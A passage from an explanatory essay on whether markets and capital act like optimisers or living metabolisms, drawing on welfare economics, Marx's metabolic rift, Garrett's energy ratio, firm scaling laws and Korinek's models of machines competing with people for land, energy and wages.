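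The result holds only for preferences where doubling everything in a basket doubles its value to the buyer. With other preferences, the same budgets can lead to several different equilibria, and one person may do far better in some than in others. The market may also no longer maximise a related measure, the budget-weighted geometric mean of everyone's benefit, but Garg and colleagues prove that each of these equilibria reaches at least 69% of the measure's highest possible value.

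*A market is a neural network*, a forum post, describes consumer welfare as the market's end result. Shoppers pay shops, shops pay their suppliers, and the money travels back up the chain much as corrections travel back through a neural network in training. The description is good but incomplete, because it leaves out that Ann's corrections are nine times as large as Ben's.

Careful economists speak of "effective demand", meaning demand backed by money. Shalizi writes that, at the extreme, a market starves people because feeding them is a less "efficient" use of food than helping the rich eat more. Shalizi blames the combination of markets and great inequality, and argues that markets would signal needs much better if people had roughly equal amounts to spend. McAllester also notes that the rich have more votes in a market, and suggests that purchases would reflect human values better if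 everyone lived on the same basic income, but then sets fairness aside.

Even if people had equal amounts of money, they could still get little if something else outspent them all. If Ann and Ben had $50 each, they would get 50 loaves each without the fund and only 5 each with it.

### Costs outside the price

Externalities are the most common way in which markets fail to serve human interests. In 2011, the economists Nicholas Muller, Robert Mendelsohn and William Nordhaus published estimates of the harm that each US industry's air pollution did to other people, much of it through early deaths. They compared this harm with the industry's value added, which is its sales minus what it pays other firms for inputs. For coal-fired power stations, the damage was between 0.8 and 5.6 times the value added.

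The range is wide because the answer depends on assumptions, such as the monetary value assigned to an early death. This doesn't mean the country should have closed all its coal plants at once, since households would have paid well above the market price to avoid blackouts. But over most of the range, the industry's harm to outsiders exceeded the value it added, and the price of electricity gave nobody a reason to reduce that harm.

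Governments can add the missing price for pollution. Shalizi notes that if a plan includes a limit on pollution, the limit has a shadow price like any other scarce resource. Cap-and-trade schemes use this idea by fixing the total and letting firms trade permits, so firms still seek profit but have to count pollution as a cost.

OxyContin, an addictive painkiller, is a different case because much of the harm fell on the people who took it. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* describes how its maker, Purdue Pharma, played down the risk of addiction, and how doctors, pharmacies and distributors all had reasons to keep selling it without a conspiracy. The consulting firm McKinsey proposed that Purdue pay distributors a rebate for each customer who overdosed. Some of this was a failure of the theorem's second condition, since Purdue misled its buyers. But people with an addiction may know exactly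 what a drug does and buy it anyway. One reader of the essay replied that the market then satisfies people's wants too well, and that what they want conflicts with what is good for them. A planner who gave people whatever they asked for would have the same problem.

### Machines that nobody can inspect

Failures of information could become more common as AI systems do more of the buying and producing. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider AI agents that shop for people. If millions of agents make unrelated mistakes about what their owners like, the mistakes roughly cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. But if the agents all err in the same direction, perhaps because a seller has learned to manipulate them, producers respond to prices that no longer reflect what people want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the extreme case a "Hollow Economy",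 in which measured output is high but the benefit to people collapses.

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model a more drastic failure. In their economy, machines use a fixed supply of electricity to make consumer goods and more machines, and each machine copies its own software into the ones it builds. The efficient machine builds one replacement for itself and otherwise makes consumer goods. A copying error might produce a machine that builds more copies, say 1.01.

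If buyers can read the software, the error does not have to cause harm. They pay less for the greedy machines, so firms have little reason to supply those machines with electricity, and the machines die out. If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, the greedy ones sell for the same price and get the same electricity. If each greedy machine makes 1.01 copies of itself per generation, one would have about 21,000 descendants after 1,000 generations, while an efficient machine would still have one. Even greedier machines then displace the greedy ones, until the whole economy consists of machines making machines and people consume nothing.

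Ely and Szentes also examine the intermediate case, where buyers get an imperfect signal of how many copies a machine makes. They prove that if the signal is less than perfect, however accurate, the only stable outcome is one with no human consumption. As the error gets smaller, the machine's advantage in copying shrinks, but the penalty for looking slightly suspicious shrinks much faster. Some errors are therefore always small enough to spread, and these small errors accumulate.

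*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post about an earlier draft, suggests changing two assumptions. Costs that rise with scale would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying, and people might control them with better contracts. The result also depends on machines inheriting errors, and a factory could stop errors from passing to later machines by installing a fresh, checked copy of the software in each one. The model is therefore best read as showing how much the welfare theorem depends on buyers knowing what they buy.

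### Moloch and the multipolar trap

A market can also go wrong even when everyone understands the situation. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) collects examples of multipolar traps, in which competitors each sacrifice something they all value because any who refuse lose out. In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if all the farms run one, each earns $700.

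If k farms run no filter, each of them earns $(1,000 − k), and each of the others earns $(700 − k). The first owner to switch off a filter goes from $700 to $999, while everyone else drops to $699. Every other owner has the same incentive to switch off, and once more than 300 have done so, even they earn less than they did when every farm ran a filter. If nothing stops them, all the owners switch off their filters and their earnings fall back to zero.

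Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg used the name in a poem to stand for whatever makes civilisation cruel. Alexander uses Moloch as a metaphor, and writes that picturing the system as an agent makes it clearer how little it resembles one.

He also explains why competition doesn't always lead to these traps. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to make coffee that Americans will drink and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take, so competition forces it to satisfy some human values. But this protection is fragile. If the plantation finds a pesticide that raises its yield but slowly poisons its customers, it gains by using the pesticide until they find out.

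Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he assumes that people are completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish might be enough. The lake example allows a rough check, since an owner who switches off the filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 farms $1 each. If being 95% selfish means valuing another farm's dollar at five cents, the owner counts the total harm as only about $50 and still switches off the filter. The owner would keep it on only if they valued another farm's dollar at 30 cents or more. Many people care that much about their neighbours, but fewer would extend that concern to a thousand competitors.

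Most of Alexander's examples have little to do with capital. Countries build weapons because their rivals do, farmers displaced hunter-gatherers who may have lived better, and cancer cells multiply at the expense of the body. The Soviet Union had almost no private capital, yet it spent a larger share of its output on the arms race than the United States did.

Central planning removes some traps. A company or state that owned all thousand fish farms would run the filters, because it would earn $700,000 a month instead of nothing. But planning creates other traps among the people who carry out the plan. Shalizi describes how they lied to Soviet planners about their resources and capacity. If every other factory exaggerates the materials it needs, an honest manager gets too few and misses the target, so all of them exaggerate and the plan gets worse for everyone. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*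 (2014) of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's book about Soviet planning, adds that a manager whose bosses counted only output did better to make ten million defective products than 9,999,999 excellent ones. It treats this as a lesser problem than the failure to get goods to the factories that could use them.

So the trap can arise in any competition where the competitors cannot bind one another to an agreement. Capitalism makes such competition part of daily life and lets the winners buy more capacity with their profits, which is the compulsion Marx described. But capitalist societies usually also have courts and a government that can require every farm on the lake to run a filter. Countries in an arms race have no comparable authority above them, so their traps may be harder to escape.

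### Does a market have a goal of its own?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* treats endless growth as the economy's goal, but it is at most the goal of many separate firms. Shalizi points out that a firm's profit is a claim on things that other people make, so it would make no sense for an entire economy to maximise its claims on itself. Shalizi does think people confront the market as an alien force whose ends, if it has any, are inhuman. But Shalizi says the same of bureaucracies and even democracies, which suggests that the sense of an alien force comes from living among millions of other people's decisions.

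In simple cases a market is an optimiser, but the buyers' wants and budgets determine what it maximises. If $40 moves from Ann to Ben before the fund arrives, the market divides the bread 50–50 instead, whereas a goal of the market's own should stay the same whoever has the money. Ann may resist the transfer, as rich people often do, but the price mechanism does nothing to prevent it.

The model of Ely and Szentes comes closest to an exception, because all output ends up going to machines even though no consumer or firm wanted that. But the cause is selection among machines with software that buyers cannot fully see, and prices only fail to stop it. Markets therefore serve whoever is spending, in proportion to how much they spend, rather than a goal of their own. They would serve a fund that never eats bread in the same way as they serve Ann and Ben.

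## Does capital have a metabolism?

A bacterium takes in sugar, rebuilds its cell and divides, all without having a goal. So capital might maintain itself as living things do even if markets have no goal. The claim is hard to assess because writers on capital use "metabolism" in four senses, and evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for another.

### Four meanings of the word

In biology, metabolism is the chemistry by which an organism turns food into energy and into its own tissue.

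Marx used the German word for metabolism, *Stoffwechsel*, literally an exchange of materials, to describe the relationship between people and nature. Korecki and Carissimo, who regard capital as artificially alive, quote his view that through labour a person "mediates, regulates, and controls the metabolism" with nature. Someone who grows potatoes, eats them and returns the waste to the field takes part in this exchange.

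Marx was especially interested in what happens when the waste doesn't go back. He had read the chemist Justus von Liebig, who warned that crops were stripping the soil of its nutrients. A tonne of wheat carries off about 20 kilograms of nitrogen, along with phosphorus and potassium. In a farming village, much of this returns to the fields as manure. If the wheat feeds London, most of the nutrients end up in the Thames, and the farmer has to buy bones or Peruvian guano to replace them. Marx wrote of an "irreparable rift" in the exchange, and blamed large-scale farming for profit and the growth of big towns. The sociologist John Bellamy Foster, who coined the term "metabolic rift", built an ecological reading of Marx around it in *Marx's Ecology* (2000). The philosopher Kohei Saito has since used Marx's notebooks on farming to argue that Marx gave up on endless economic growth late in life.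 Other Marxists dispute this.

The nitrogen part of the rift turned out to be reparable. Since 1913 factories have made fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, but they mostly use fossil fuels to do it, and the fertiliser that runs off fields pollutes rivers. Soviet collective farms also shipped grain to cities and polluted rivers, so private profit can't be the whole cause. Whatever its cause, the rift is poor evidence that capital has a metabolism, because in Marx's account the metabolism is between people and nature, and capital disrupts it.

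Nineteenth-century writers used *Stoffwechsel* (metabolism) for many kinds of exchange, and Marx also applied it to trade. *How AI Evolved In Money*, from indi.ca, cites his phrase "society's metabolic process" as further evidence that capital is literally alive, but the passage is about how quickly goods change hands.

Environmental researchers use "social metabolism" to mean the materials and energy that a society takes in, measured in tonnes and joules. According to a summary of a United Nations report by the news service DevelopmentAid, the world used 30 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and now uses 106 billion a year. That is 39 kilograms per person per day, up from 23. The report, the International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, warns that without urgent action extraction could rise by 60% between 2020 and 2060. Only 6.9% of the 106 billion tonnes comes from recycled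 sources, according to Recycling Magazine's *Global circularity rate fell to 6.9%*.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* reports that the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules (EJ, a billion billion joules) in 2025, up 1.7% in a year, and that 86% of it came from fossil fuels. Averaged over the year, 600 EJ is about 2,300 watts per person, while a human body runs on about 100. Much of the difference does no useful work, because about two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels escapes during combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*.

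These figures are for human society as a whole, including food and home heating. Social metabolism also exists outside capitalism, as in a monastery or the Soviet Union. A closer measure of capital would separate what people use up from what goes into lasting things. Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about half of the materials extracted each year go into long-lived stocks such as buildings, roads and machines, though these include the houses people live in.

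The boldest use of "metabolism" treats the whole economy as an organism. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called money the blood of the commonwealth. He described tax collectors as the veins that carried it to the treasury, public payments as the arteries that carried it out again, and colonies as the commonwealth's children. In a 2020 paper, Nate Hagens, who left finance to teach about energy and ecology, argues that people seek comfort and status and organise into firms and nations to pursue financial surplus, which takes energy. Together, in his account, they form a mindless, energy-hungry "superorganism" that nobody steers.

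Biologists call ant colonies and beehives "superorganisms". Colonies compete with one another, so over millions of years selection favoured those whose members worked well together. But there is only one world economy, so selection among economies can't have shaped it into a well-organised whole, though selection may have shaped the firms inside it.

### Five tests for a living metabolism

Biologists have no agreed definition of life, but five features come up often:

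- Throughput: it takes in energy and matter and gives off waste.
- Self-repair: it replaces what wears out.
- Production of its own parts: it makes the components that make it. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis in the early 1970s. A cell makes the enzymes that build the cell, whereas a car factory makes cars.
- A boundary that it builds itself, such as a cell's membrane.
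- Reproduction: it makes separate copies that inherit its features.

An organism can fail one of these tests, as a sterile mule does, so they indicate how closely capital resembles an organism. In this table, "capital" means the world's capital goods and the investment that renews them, but not workers.

| | Throughput | Self-repair | Makes its own parts | Boundary | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
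| Capital | Yes | Only through workers | Machines help make machines, but workers are still needed | Property law, not a physical edge | Expands, but has no separate offspring |
| Firm | Yes | Yes, by replacing staff and equipment | Few, since it buys most of them | Sharp, but legal | Occasional spin-offs |
| City | Yes | Yes | Some, but it brings in most materials and many people | Vague | Rare, by founding another city |
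| Flame | Yes | Regains its shape after a draught | Makes the heat that keeps it going, but no lasting parts | A hot edge, but no membrane | Spreads, without inheritance |
| Virus | None outside a host cell | None of its own | The host cell makes them | A protein coat | Yes, inside a host |

Measuring material and energy use can't show whether capital has a metabolism in the way a living thing does. A forest fire has an enormous throughput and spreads, but nobody thinks it is alive.

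Capital cannot yet repair itself or make all its own parts without workers, so whether it passes these two tests depends on whether workers count as part of it. If they do, it passes easily, but only because it then contains billions of organisms that do the repairing. A medieval village would pass for the same reason. Writers who call the economy alive tend to count people as its cells when they discuss how it maintains itself, but as its food when they discuss what it does to people.

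The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by changing what the parts are. In his theory the economy consists of payments, and each payment makes further payments possible, since whoever receives the money can spend it. People belong to the economy's surroundings. This fits Marx's circuit of money quite well and gives the economy a clear boundary, because an event either is a payment or isn't. But an enzyme in a cell physically builds the next molecule, whereas a person or a program still has to decide to make the next payment.

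A virus has no metabolism, yet it spreads at its host's expense. So capital could harm people even if it fails most of these tests.

### The clover and the bee

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) answers the usual objection to treating machines as living things, which is that people have to build them. Butler invents a treatise whose author asks whether anyone would say that red clover has no reproductive system because it needs the bumblebee's help. The bee, he says, is part of the clover's reproductive system, and people could be part of the machines'. He adds that a machine need not come from a machine of its own kind, and that it is more like a society whose many parts each have their own breeders.

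Butler's reply defeats the simplest form of the objection, since needing help doesn't rule out reproduction. It also fits how people behave, because a machinist works for wages and incidentally helps produce more machines, much as a bee seeks nectar and pollinates clover by accident.

But people do far more to reproduce a loom than a bee does to reproduce clover. The bee moves some pollen, and the plant then grows from a seed. People design the loom, mine the ore, cast the parts and bolt them together. If bees had to assemble each leaf, botanists would say that bees make clover. A loom is more like a virus in this respect, because a host builds the virus too. But a virus carries its own instructions, while a loom's plans are in drawings, software and engineers' heads.

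People can also agree to give up a machine, which bees have never done with clover. In 2023 Germany closed its last three nuclear power stations while they still worked, because its parliament had passed a law requiring it. If machines took over design, mining and assembly, they would depend much less on people, and Butler's comparison would become more accurate.

### How the cost of upkeep sets the rate of growth

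A metabolism has to cover its own upkeep before it can grow. The mathematician John von Neumann built this idea into a model of an economy published in 1937. The model is a set of recipes, each turning certain goods at the start of a round into other goods at the end. The ingredients include workers' food as well as seed and coal. For the economy to grow by a factor g each round, it must produce at least g times as much of every good as it uses up. Von Neumann showed how to find the mix of recipes that makes g as large as possible.

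With only one good, the calculation is simple:

g = output ÷ everything used up to produce it

Suppose producing 100 units takes 50 units to replace worn-out capital goods and 30 for the workers' upkeep. Then g = 100/80 = 1.25, so the economy grows by a quarter each round. In a second economy, machines do the workers' jobs and need 10 units of upkeep instead of 30, so g = 100/60, or about 1.67.

| Round | Output with workers | Output with machines instead |
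|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 125 | 167 |
| 5 | 305 | 1,286 |
| 10 | 931 | 16,538 |

After ten rounds the second economy is about 18 times the size of the first, although it saved only 20 of every 100 units.

The example depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that all of the surplus goes back into production, so workers get only their upkeep and owners get nothing. If people consumed the surplus instead, both economies would stay at 100. The 10 units must cover every cost of the new machines, including building them. Land, ore and energy must never run short, which is a strange assumption for an economy that grows 165-fold. Machines must also be able to do every job, because any task that still needs people brings back part of the 30.

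The example also leaves out what happens to the former workers. Suppose the second economy sets aside 30 units every round to support them. Its output grows more slowly at first, reaching 117 after one round, but it overtakes the first economy in the fourth round and reaches about 4,200 by the tenth. So it could support the same people indefinitely and still grow much faster than the first economy. Now suppose support rises with output, as it would if the population or its standard of living grew as fast as the economy. Then g = 100/90, or 1.11, and the second economy grows more slowly than the one that never automated. The advantage of automation in this model comes entirely from not having to support more people, or support them better, as the economy grows.

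### Garrett's fixed ratio

Timothy Garrett, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Utah, has tried to turn the metabolic description into a physical law. In *Past production constrains current energy demands* (2020), Garrett, Grasselli and Keen compare civilisation to a child who runs on about 50 watts. Nearly all of the child's food goes on keeping the body working. A small surplus becomes new tissue, and the larger body needs more food from then on. Today's appetite therefore reflects all past growth. Garrett proposes that the world's energy use likewise depends on everything people have ever produced:

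W = w × E

Here E is the energy the world uses in a year, W is the inflation-adjusted sum of all yearly production throughout history, and w is a constant.

The data fit surprisingly well for half a century. In *Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history* (2022), Garrett, Grasselli and Keen found that between 1970 and 2019 the world had about $5.5 trillion of cumulative production, in 2019 dollars, for each exajoule of yearly energy use. The ratio varied by only about 4%. Other economic measures did not keep pace with energy in this way:

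| | Growth from 1970 to 2019 |
|---|---|
| Yearly energy use | 2.8-fold |
| Cumulative production (W) | 2.7-fold |
| Yearly production | 4.5-fold |
| Stock of physical capital | 7.9-fold |

The last row is a problem for anyone using Garrett's work to argue that capital has a metabolism. Garrett's "wealth" includes past consumption, such as every restaurant meal ever eaten. Physical capital, which should be the body in the analogy, grew almost three times as much as energy use.

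If W is always w times E, then a year's production must equal w times that year's increase in energy use, so real production would fall to zero if energy use merely held steady. Garrett and colleagues accept this and suggest that it would show up as runaway inflation. But in 2020 the world's energy use fell and people still produced more than $80 trillion of goods and services. The reply is that the rule holds only over longer periods. Even with ten-year averages, though, the ratio of production to the yearly increase in energy use varies widely for something meant to be constant, at 5.9 plus or minus 2.2.

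Garrett's work has been controversial since 2011, when the journal *Climatic Change* printed his first paper on the subject beside two critical commentaries. One argued that energy and economic systems change too much for simple rules to predict them. In *Criticisms from Climatic Change*, Garrett (2014) answers that the critics made a mistake like confusing speed with acceleration, and complains that the editors refused to print a reply.

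Brian Hanley argues in *Toward better understanding of energy in economics* (2025) that the ratio cannot be constant because it averages over some 359 million firms whose production methods are always changing. That conclusion goes too far, because an average can stay steady while its components change, but the argument does mean there is no obvious reason to expect a constant. Hanley's historical evidence is stronger. *Critique of 'Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history'* (2025) assembles separate estimates of past energy use, which are much lower for the years before 1970 than the figures Garrett used. With these estimates, the ratio was far higher in earlier centuries and only levelled off around 1970.

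Reviewers of that paper raise further problems. Blair Fix, a political economist, doubts that anyone can measure inflation in centuries when most of what people did had no price. Andrew Jarvis objects that adding up all past production ignores decay. Garrett replies that the adjustment for inflation accounts for decay, and that errors about the distant past matter little because most of the total is recent. Richard Nolthenius, an astronomer who checked the figures independently, reports in *A response to the Hanley submission critique* that the ratio has been essentially constant since 1970. Hanley largely agrees about that period, although he finds a slight upward trend.

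A steady ratio over fifty years is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both quantities rose by about 2% a year, and any two smooth curves that grow at the same average rate will have a nearly constant ratio. A better test is whether the ratio holds when one of them slows down. Between 2010 and 2017 energy use grew by 1.6% a year, while the formula implied 2.4%. By 2019 the ratio was 5.8, above its usual range. In 2025 energy supply grew by 1.7% and cumulative production by roughly 2.4%. Garrett and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a sustained fall in energy use relative to cumulative production would be a sign of decoupling, meaning that production was becoming less dependent on energy. These figures suggest decoupling, though it may take another decade to be sure.

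### Companies don't grow up

The physicist Geoffrey West is known for work on how the features of animals and cities change with size. A mammal's energy supply rises with its body mass to the power of 3/4, while the energy it needs for upkeep rises in direct proportion to its mass. If one mammal is 10,000 times as heavy as another, it has 1,000 times the supply but needs 10,000 times as much for upkeep. As a young mammal grows, upkeep therefore takes a growing share of its energy, and it reaches its adult size when none is left for growth.

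West and others applied the same approach to firms. In *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (2021), Zhang, Kempes and colleagues analysed the accounts of 31,553 companies listed in the United States and 3,160 listed in China. Among profitable American companies, net income rose with assets to the power of about 0.85. A company with ten times the assets of another therefore had about seven times the income, or roughly 30% less per dollar of assets. The Chinese figure was close, at 0.83, even though the two economies are very different.

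Zhang and colleagues derived from this a growth curve in which a typical American company's assets grow roughly in proportion to t^5.8, where t is time. Growth is fast at first, but the percentage rate keeps falling, and a company twice as old grows at about half the rate. Unlike a mammal, a company on this curve never naturally stops growing. Cities' output rises faster than their population, and the theory predicts that cities grow ever faster.

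So companies do follow regular patterns, but not the same ones as animals. One reason is that companies can borrow. In the American data, debt funded about half of their assets on average. Zhang and colleagues think this ability to borrow against the future may be unique to markets. They also can't explain the 0.85, whereas West and others derived the mammal's 3/4 from the branching of blood vessels. The study covers only listed companies, which have already done better than most.

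The stock market grew exponentially, although the typical company in it did not. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because new companies keep replacing those that disappear. If capital resembles anything biological here, it resembles a population of organisms. A population can keep growing while its members grow more slowly and die, and it has no body, appetite or adult size of its own.

### What the metabolic description predicts

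West's equation for a growing mammal has a close relative in economics. If m is body mass, and a and b are constants, the animal's growth per unit of time is

a × m^(3/4) − b × m

In 1956 the economist Robert Solow described how an economy's stock of capital K grows:

s × K^α − d × K

Here s depends on how much people save, d is the rate at which capital wears out, and α is a number below 1, often about a third. The equations have the same form. In both, income rises more slowly than upkeep, so growth stops unless something changes, which in Solow's model is usually an improvement in technology. Ordinary economics therefore already contains the main prediction of comparing an economy to a growing body.

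The engineer Carey King makes a more distinctive prediction in his book *The Economic Superorganism*, using a model that tracks natural resources, wages and debt together. According to Economics from the Top Down's *A Review of Carey King's 'The Economic Superorganism'* (2021), the model predicts that workers' share of income should fall when resource use levels off. This happened in the United States when energy use per person stopped rising, and King had not tuned the model to produce it. The match is impressive, but in the same decades American unions weakened and imports from low-wage countries grew, which may also have lowered workers' share. King's later *Interdependence of Growth, Structure, Size and Resource Consumption During an Economic Growth Cycle* (2021) gives bargaining power a large role. In it, profits fall and wages hold up if workers have full bargaining power, and wages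 fall only if they lose it. An economist would expect much the same result without the idea of a superorganism.

The metabolic view and ordinary economics disagree most about how far growth can separate from the use of physical resources. Over the past 75 years the world economy grew 14-fold and energy demand six-fold, according to the Energy Institute, so energy use per unit of output fell by more than half. Many economists would expect this fall to continue as long as people keep inventing better methods. King's model offers a different explanation, in which output temporarily grows faster than resource use as an economy nears its physical limits, even without any gain in efficiency. Circle Economy's *The Circularity Gap Report 2026* (2026) gives the metabolic view some support, finding that output per tonne of material has barely improved in a decade. If energy use per unit of output also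 stopped falling, despite high energy prices and steady invention, that would be better evidence for the metabolic view than any similarity between money and blood.

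## How machines and people could compete for land, energy and materials

If growth continues to depend on physical resources, a growing stock of machines will need land, electricity and metals that people also want. People could lose access to these resources through ordinary sales, without anyone seizing them. When two buyers want the same field, the owner sells to the higher bidder, who may have more money but need the field less.

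About a billion people in Africa, 78% of the population, already cannot afford a healthy diet, according to *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*. Machines did not cause this, but it shows that being free to trade doesn't guarantee anyone enough to eat. How much people can bid for resources depends on what they own and earn, and since most people own little, their wages matter most.

### Work, but not a living

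If $0.50 of computing can do whatever a clerk does in an hour, an employer has no reason to pay the clerk more than $0.50 an hour. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, says in a lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, that if a machine can do a job, competition eventually drives the wage down to the cost of the machine. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do.

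Many economists reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose the clerk and the computer can do either of two jobs:

| | Invoices checked | or pages translated |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of the clerk's time | 20 | 1 |
| $0.50 of computing | 20 | 5 |

Checking 20 invoices takes the clerk as long as translating one page, but it takes the computer as long as translating five. So the clerk should check invoices and the computer should translate. This gives the clerk a job, but an hour of the clerk's work saves the employer only $0.50 of computing, so the employer will pay at most $0.50 an hour.

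If the clerk needs $10 a day for food and shelter and can work ten hours a day, the clerk must earn $1 an hour to survive. At the actual wage of 50 cents, that would take 20 hours of work a day. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* also argues that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* is more optimistic and predicts that radiologists will specialise in judgement while machines read routine scans, but it acknowledges that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides share the gains.

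The $0.50 has to be the price of renting the computing, which can be much higher than the cost of producing it. If every chip were busy with work worth $5, an employer would have to pay $5 to rent one, and the clerk could charge nearly as much. A shortage of chips could therefore hold wages up for a while, though it would also give chip makers a reason to build more. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the $0.50 would fall to about $0.04 within a year.

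Shortages of materials could have the opposite effect. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) points out that human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, whereas most machines use materials that are being depleted. Shortages might make machines so expensive that people keep some of the simpler jobs. This is more plausible for robots, which need motors and metal, than for software.

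Wages could also rise for a long time before they fell. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation, which replaces workers, and the accumulation of capital goods, which makes the remaining workers more productive. If there are always enough complex tasks that machines cannot do, wages may rise forever. But in a simulation from their work, which Korinek shows in the lecture, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks and then collapse. If that is right, good wages early in automation are weak evidence about what wages will be later.

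### People and machines as two populations

Economists usually treat people as having wants and machines as tools for meeting them. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, describes both as entities that absorb resources, supply services and multiply. A person absorbs food and schooling and supplies work, while a server absorbs electricity and spare parts and supplies computing. Korinek imagines a visitor from another galaxy who sees people constantly checking little black boxes and cannot tell whether the people or the boxes are in charge.

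One equation describes how each population changes:

N_i′ = G_i(x_i) × N_i

N_i is the number of entities of type i, either people or machines, and N_i′ is the number in the next period. Each entity absorbs an amount x_i of resources, and G_i is the resulting growth factor. If G_i is 1.02, the population grows by 2%. Subsistence is the value of x_i at which G_i equals 1 and the population stays the same size.

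Another equation links the two populations:

X_h + X_m = Y

Total output, Y, is divided between what people use, X_h, and what machines use, X_m. For a given output, anything that goes to machines is therefore unavailable to people. But machines may also raise output, which depends on the work of both people and machines and on T, a resource in fixed supply such as land.

Machines could compete with people for resources without wanting anything. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, notes that an entity can absorb resources without being conscious. A server farm "multiplies" if its owner spends its earnings on a second one.

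Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives a simple formula for output:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, A_h and A_m are their productivity, and α is the share of output that goes to whoever owns the land. For illustration, let T be 100 and α be ½, and let a machine do exactly as much work as a person. A person needs 1 unit of output per period to subsist and a machine needs 0.25. Once both populations have stopped growing or shrinking, the formula gives these results:

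| | No machines | Machines, but people own all the land | Machines own all the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 133 | 0 |
| Machines | 0 | 267 | 1,600 |
| Output | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Pay for one worker | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Total land rent | 50 | 100 | 200 |

In the middle column, wages cover only a quarter of what people need, but rent from their land covers the rest, and there are more people than before. If the population had stayed at 100, each person would have 1.25 units, a quarter more than without machines. In the last column, the technology and the land are the same, but people have only their wages and die out.

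The machines also have to need little upkeep. In the first column, one more worker of either kind adds only 0.5 units of output. A machine that needed 0.6 units to run would use more than it added, so its upkeep would come out of what people have.

No machine legally owns land today. Korinek suggests that large technology companies are an early form of machine owners, because they spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves while their shareholders have little control. The comparison is loose, since shareholders still receive dividends and can sell their shares.

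Korinek also derives what he calls an "Iron Law". If machines keep getting more productive, human wages and the human population both tend towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- People keep all the income beyond what the machines need for their own upkeep.
- Machines have no use for the scarce resources that go into the things people consume.
- Machines need something that only people can help to make.

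Electricity and land make the second condition hard to meet on Earth, and full automation would remove the third. The remaining condition is ownership, which people have today but might not be able to keep. The law also assumes, as Malthus did, that populations grow when incomes rise. In rich countries people have had fewer children as they became richer, so a human population need not grow until it uses up its gains.

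### Does an economy need human customers?

Korinek rejects as a fallacy the common objection that machines cannot take everything because someone has to buy what they make. Demand comes from anyone or anything with money to spend, and in the last column of the table the machines spend all their income on their own upkeep. A copper mine could sell to a chip factory, the chip factory to a data centre, and the data centre could sell the mine the software that runs its robots.

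Part of today's economy already works like this. Korinek divides American spending in 2018 into $13.9 trillion of consumption, which people absorbed, $3.6 trillion of investment, which machines absorbed, and $3.5 trillion of government spending, which they shared. He thinks this understates the machines' share, because national accounts count much of firms' spending on running machines as a cost of production. But investment also includes new houses, and much of the rest goes into factories and shops whose owners expect the final buyers to be people.

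The objection holds for particular firms. A supermarket chain would go bankrupt if its customers lost their wages, while a maker of cooling equipment for data centres might be barely affected. Many owners are in the supermarket's position, so they would have a selfish reason to support payments to people without jobs. But purchases and sales could still balance in an economy that continued without human customers.

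### When land is the bottleneck

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, explain why scarce land matters more to wages than the machines themselves. They start with an economy that uses only capital and labour:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Suppose machine labour can replace human labour one for one, and 100 people each earn $10 an hour. If a new machine lowers the going wage to $9.95, the workers together lose $5 an hour. The owners of ordinary capital gain exactly that amount, because labour has become cheaper relative to what they own.

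That is only the immediate effect. Higher returns lead owners to build more factories and equipment, which makes workers more productive again. If people can build more of everything that production needs, wages can return to $10. Workers' share of total income still falls towards zero as machines multiply, but their wages can buy as much as before.

The result changes if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. Each additional worker, human or machine, then leaves less land per worker, so wages fall and landowners collect the gains. Even if production itself needed no land, workers might have to move further from the city centre as richer bidders took the best sites.

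Thomas Malthus described a similar process in 1798, in which population grew until most people had just enough to live on. If wages fell below subsistence, some workers died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Epoch AI points out that machines would prevent this recovery if they can run on less than people need to live, because they would take the place of the missing workers.

Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to benefit at first, since machines need a lot of silicon and people have little use for it. Trouble would begin as machines bid up the price of land and energy. Even without famine, the population could shrink if people decided they could not afford the space and education they want for their children, and had too few to replace themselves. A falling birth rate is poor evidence that this has begun, because birth rates fell in many countries long before AI.

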